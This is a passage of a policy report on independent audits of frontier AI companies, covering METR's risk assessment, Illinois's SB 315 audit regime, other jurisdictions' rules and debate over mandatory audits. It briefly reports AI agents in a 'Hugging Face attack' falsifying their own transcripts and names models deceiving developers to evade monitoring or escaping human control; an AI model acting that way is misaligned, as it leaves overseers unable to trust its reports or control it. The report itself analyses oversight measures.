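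In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR described its *Frontier Risk Report* as "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date." METR had access to internal models and private information at four companies, which is more than a typical AAL-1 audit involves, since those concentrate on one system.

But the report covers only one month, and METR relied heavily on the companies' own accounts of their monitoring. METR had itself attacked the monitoring systems at only one of the four companies, Anthropic. An AAL-2 auditor would base its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered itself. The report therefore belongs near the top of AAL-1, so even METR's broadest assessment would probably not have caught a company that set out to deceive it.

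### What Illinois will require from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. California and New York already regulated large AI developers, but Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

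The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Beginning January 1, 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a largely unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model's escape from human control. A chatbot that harms its users one at a time, as in Transluce's mental health study, falls outside the definition.

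The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, it couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor, though OpenAI could. The Act doesn't create a license or an official list of auditors, so a company would decide whether a candidate qualified, at least until someone challenged its choice.

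The company chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor still has a reason to be lenient if it wants the contract again the next year, and the Act doesn't limit how often a company can change auditors or how long it can keep the same one. In this respect, Illinois's system is more like Gujarat's before the experiment than during it.

Auditors must report whether the company substantially complied with its duties under the Act's main section, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this scope relatively modest because the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework and doesn't judge whether the model's safeguards are adequate.

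The same section of the Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section would arguably have to compare the company's public claims with its private evidence. METR did something similar when it pointed out that Anthropic's public risk report conveyed less uncertainty about its research speed than the private one.

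The company must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The Act sets no minimum length for the audit, so a company could satisfy it with a few weeks of document review or with an investigation close to AAL-2.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. "Trade secrets" is a broad category and could well cover the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November study.

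The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. But it doesn't give officials a clear right to demand one, and it doesn't expressly let auditors tell the public that a redaction was unjustified. Anthropic's voluntary agreement with METR does let the auditor say so, and on this point it protects readers better than the law will.

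The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum fine for skipping a first audit would therefore be about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. For companies this large, damage to their reputation would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine. The Act penalizes only developers and doesn't supervise auditors, though an auditor that did careless work might lose a contract or be sued under other laws.

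Companies will also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Besides deaths and injuries, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack, in which some agents falsified their own transcripts, might have qualified. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the Act lets the company make that judgment first.

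### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that it used none. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a company follows its own framework.

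New York's legislature initially included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents promptly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the New York law's definitions and structure are very close to those of the California and Illinois laws. New York could therefore restore the audit requirement without redesigning its law.

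Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time to test the most capable models for severe risks, according to a summary by AVERI that MINT Research reports. A company can skip the outside test if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but signing is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

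The EU code focuses on testing the model, while Illinois focuses on the company's conduct. A company could therefore pass an Illinois audit with a dangerous model, or ignore its own safety rules and still have its model pass a European evaluation. The two approaches would be stronger together, and several companies will be subject to both.

Congress may replace the state rules. A bipartisan bill introduced on June 4, 2026, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind but freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In Illinois, a company can satisfy parts of the state law by complying with a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, provided the federal law also requires independent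 audits.

### Three arrangements compared

The table compares an invited review, such as METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, with the embedded pilots of late 2026 and the audit that Illinois will require.

| Function | Voluntary review | Embedded pilot | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory access | No; the company decides | No; a contract sets the limits | Yes, to materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
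| Appointment and payment | Company invites; some evaluators refuse payment | Company invites; some evaluators refuse payment | Company chooses and may pay; payment can't depend on the result |
| Legal independence rules | No; evaluators set their own | No; contracts and evaluators' own rules | Yes, a ban on financial interests in either direction |
| Common standard | No binding one | No binding one | Partly; the law sets duties, but each company writes its own framework |
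| Duty to report | No; the company may have a veto | Depends on the contract | Yes, a published summary and redacted report |
| Liability | Mainly under the contract | Mainly under the contract | Fines for the company; none for the auditor under the Act |
| Supervision of auditors | No | No | No |

The Illinois audit regime improves on voluntary testing most in access and reporting. A company that expects bad findings can't refuse the audit, and it can't keep the report secret afterward, although it can redact it. This is a large improvement for companies that have never invited METR or any other outside group to examine them, but a smaller one for Anthropic, because it has already given METR broad access and a right to publish.

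The last row shows the biggest difference from financial auditing. Without a supervisor, nobody routinely checks whether an auditor did the work it describes. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The KPMG scandal shows that such a body can have leaks, but federal authorities could at least prosecute the people responsible and fine the firm.

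### Should governments make audits compulsory?

The best reason to compel audits is that the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to ask for one. MINT Research summarizes an argument from Apollo Research about problems that arise during training. Developers already investigate faults that make their products worse, so an outsider is most useful for examining faults they have little reason to investigate. A voluntary system also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for scrutiny and publish criticism while their competitors do neither.

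Brundage and colleagues add that governments often wait for a disaster before requiring independent checks. The United States did not make drug companies seek approval before selling a medicine until after a toxic one had killed more than 100 people in 1937. Waiting for a disaster would be a poor way to learn that AI needs such checks if the worst AI accidents could be far larger than that one.

Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, argued that Illinois's audit mandate was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) similarly wrote in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law "describes a profession that does not exist."

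Qualified auditors are in short supply. If the law covers eight companies and each annual audit takes ten people three months, the audits would require 20 person-years of work every year, equal to more than half of METR's staff. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answers that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law itself will encourage people to enter the field. It is probably right about the simpler parts of the audit. Someone with experience in security or corporate compliance can check access records and release approvals without being an expert on deceptive models. But a few specialists would still have to decide whether the technical evidence supports the company's claims, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

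Box-ticking is a more serious objection, because the Illinois law may encourage it. A company has to follow the framework it writes, so vague promises are safer for it than precise ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one existing commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input," which a company can't really break. An auditor could find perfect compliance with a framework full of such sentences. Companies could also weaken a commitment before an audit, as four of them have already done with their pledges to pause. Illinois will require them to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which gives critics something to object to but doesn't prevent the change. A minimum standard for the frameworks, which the center wants other states to adopt, would be a better remedy.

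Large accounting firms might also take over the work. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards," a phrase accountants already use for their own rules. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC have the staff, insurance and standard procedures for annual audits, and the law lets them hire technical experts as contractors. A small evaluator could end up running a few tests for a firm that spends most of the budget reviewing documents.

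Accounting firms also have conflicts of interest. PwC, for example, became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and it is unclear whether such a relationship would count as a "financial interest" under the Illinois law. But a firm with thousands of clients could survive losing one AI company more easily than METR could survive losing access to all of them. Even so, Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts although Enron provided only a small share of its revenue. Mixed teams of accountants and evaluators, with an evaluator in charge of the technical conclusions, seem better than leaving the whole audit to either group.

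Governments could also write standards into law too early. A law based on the best practice of 2023 would probably have required outsiders to test each finished model before release. Companies might then have focused on those tests and neglected internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR's methods have changed substantially even within 2026.

Illinois has mostly avoided this mistake by leaving the technical methods open. But nobody yet knows what a good Illinois audit consists of, and the first few auditors may set the standard by default. If they accept weak evidence, companies will have little reason to offer later auditors more. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue nonbinding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The agency must also report to the legislature every year, beginning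 by January 1, 2029, and can recommend changes to the law. The first audits should be available to learn from by the time the first report is due.
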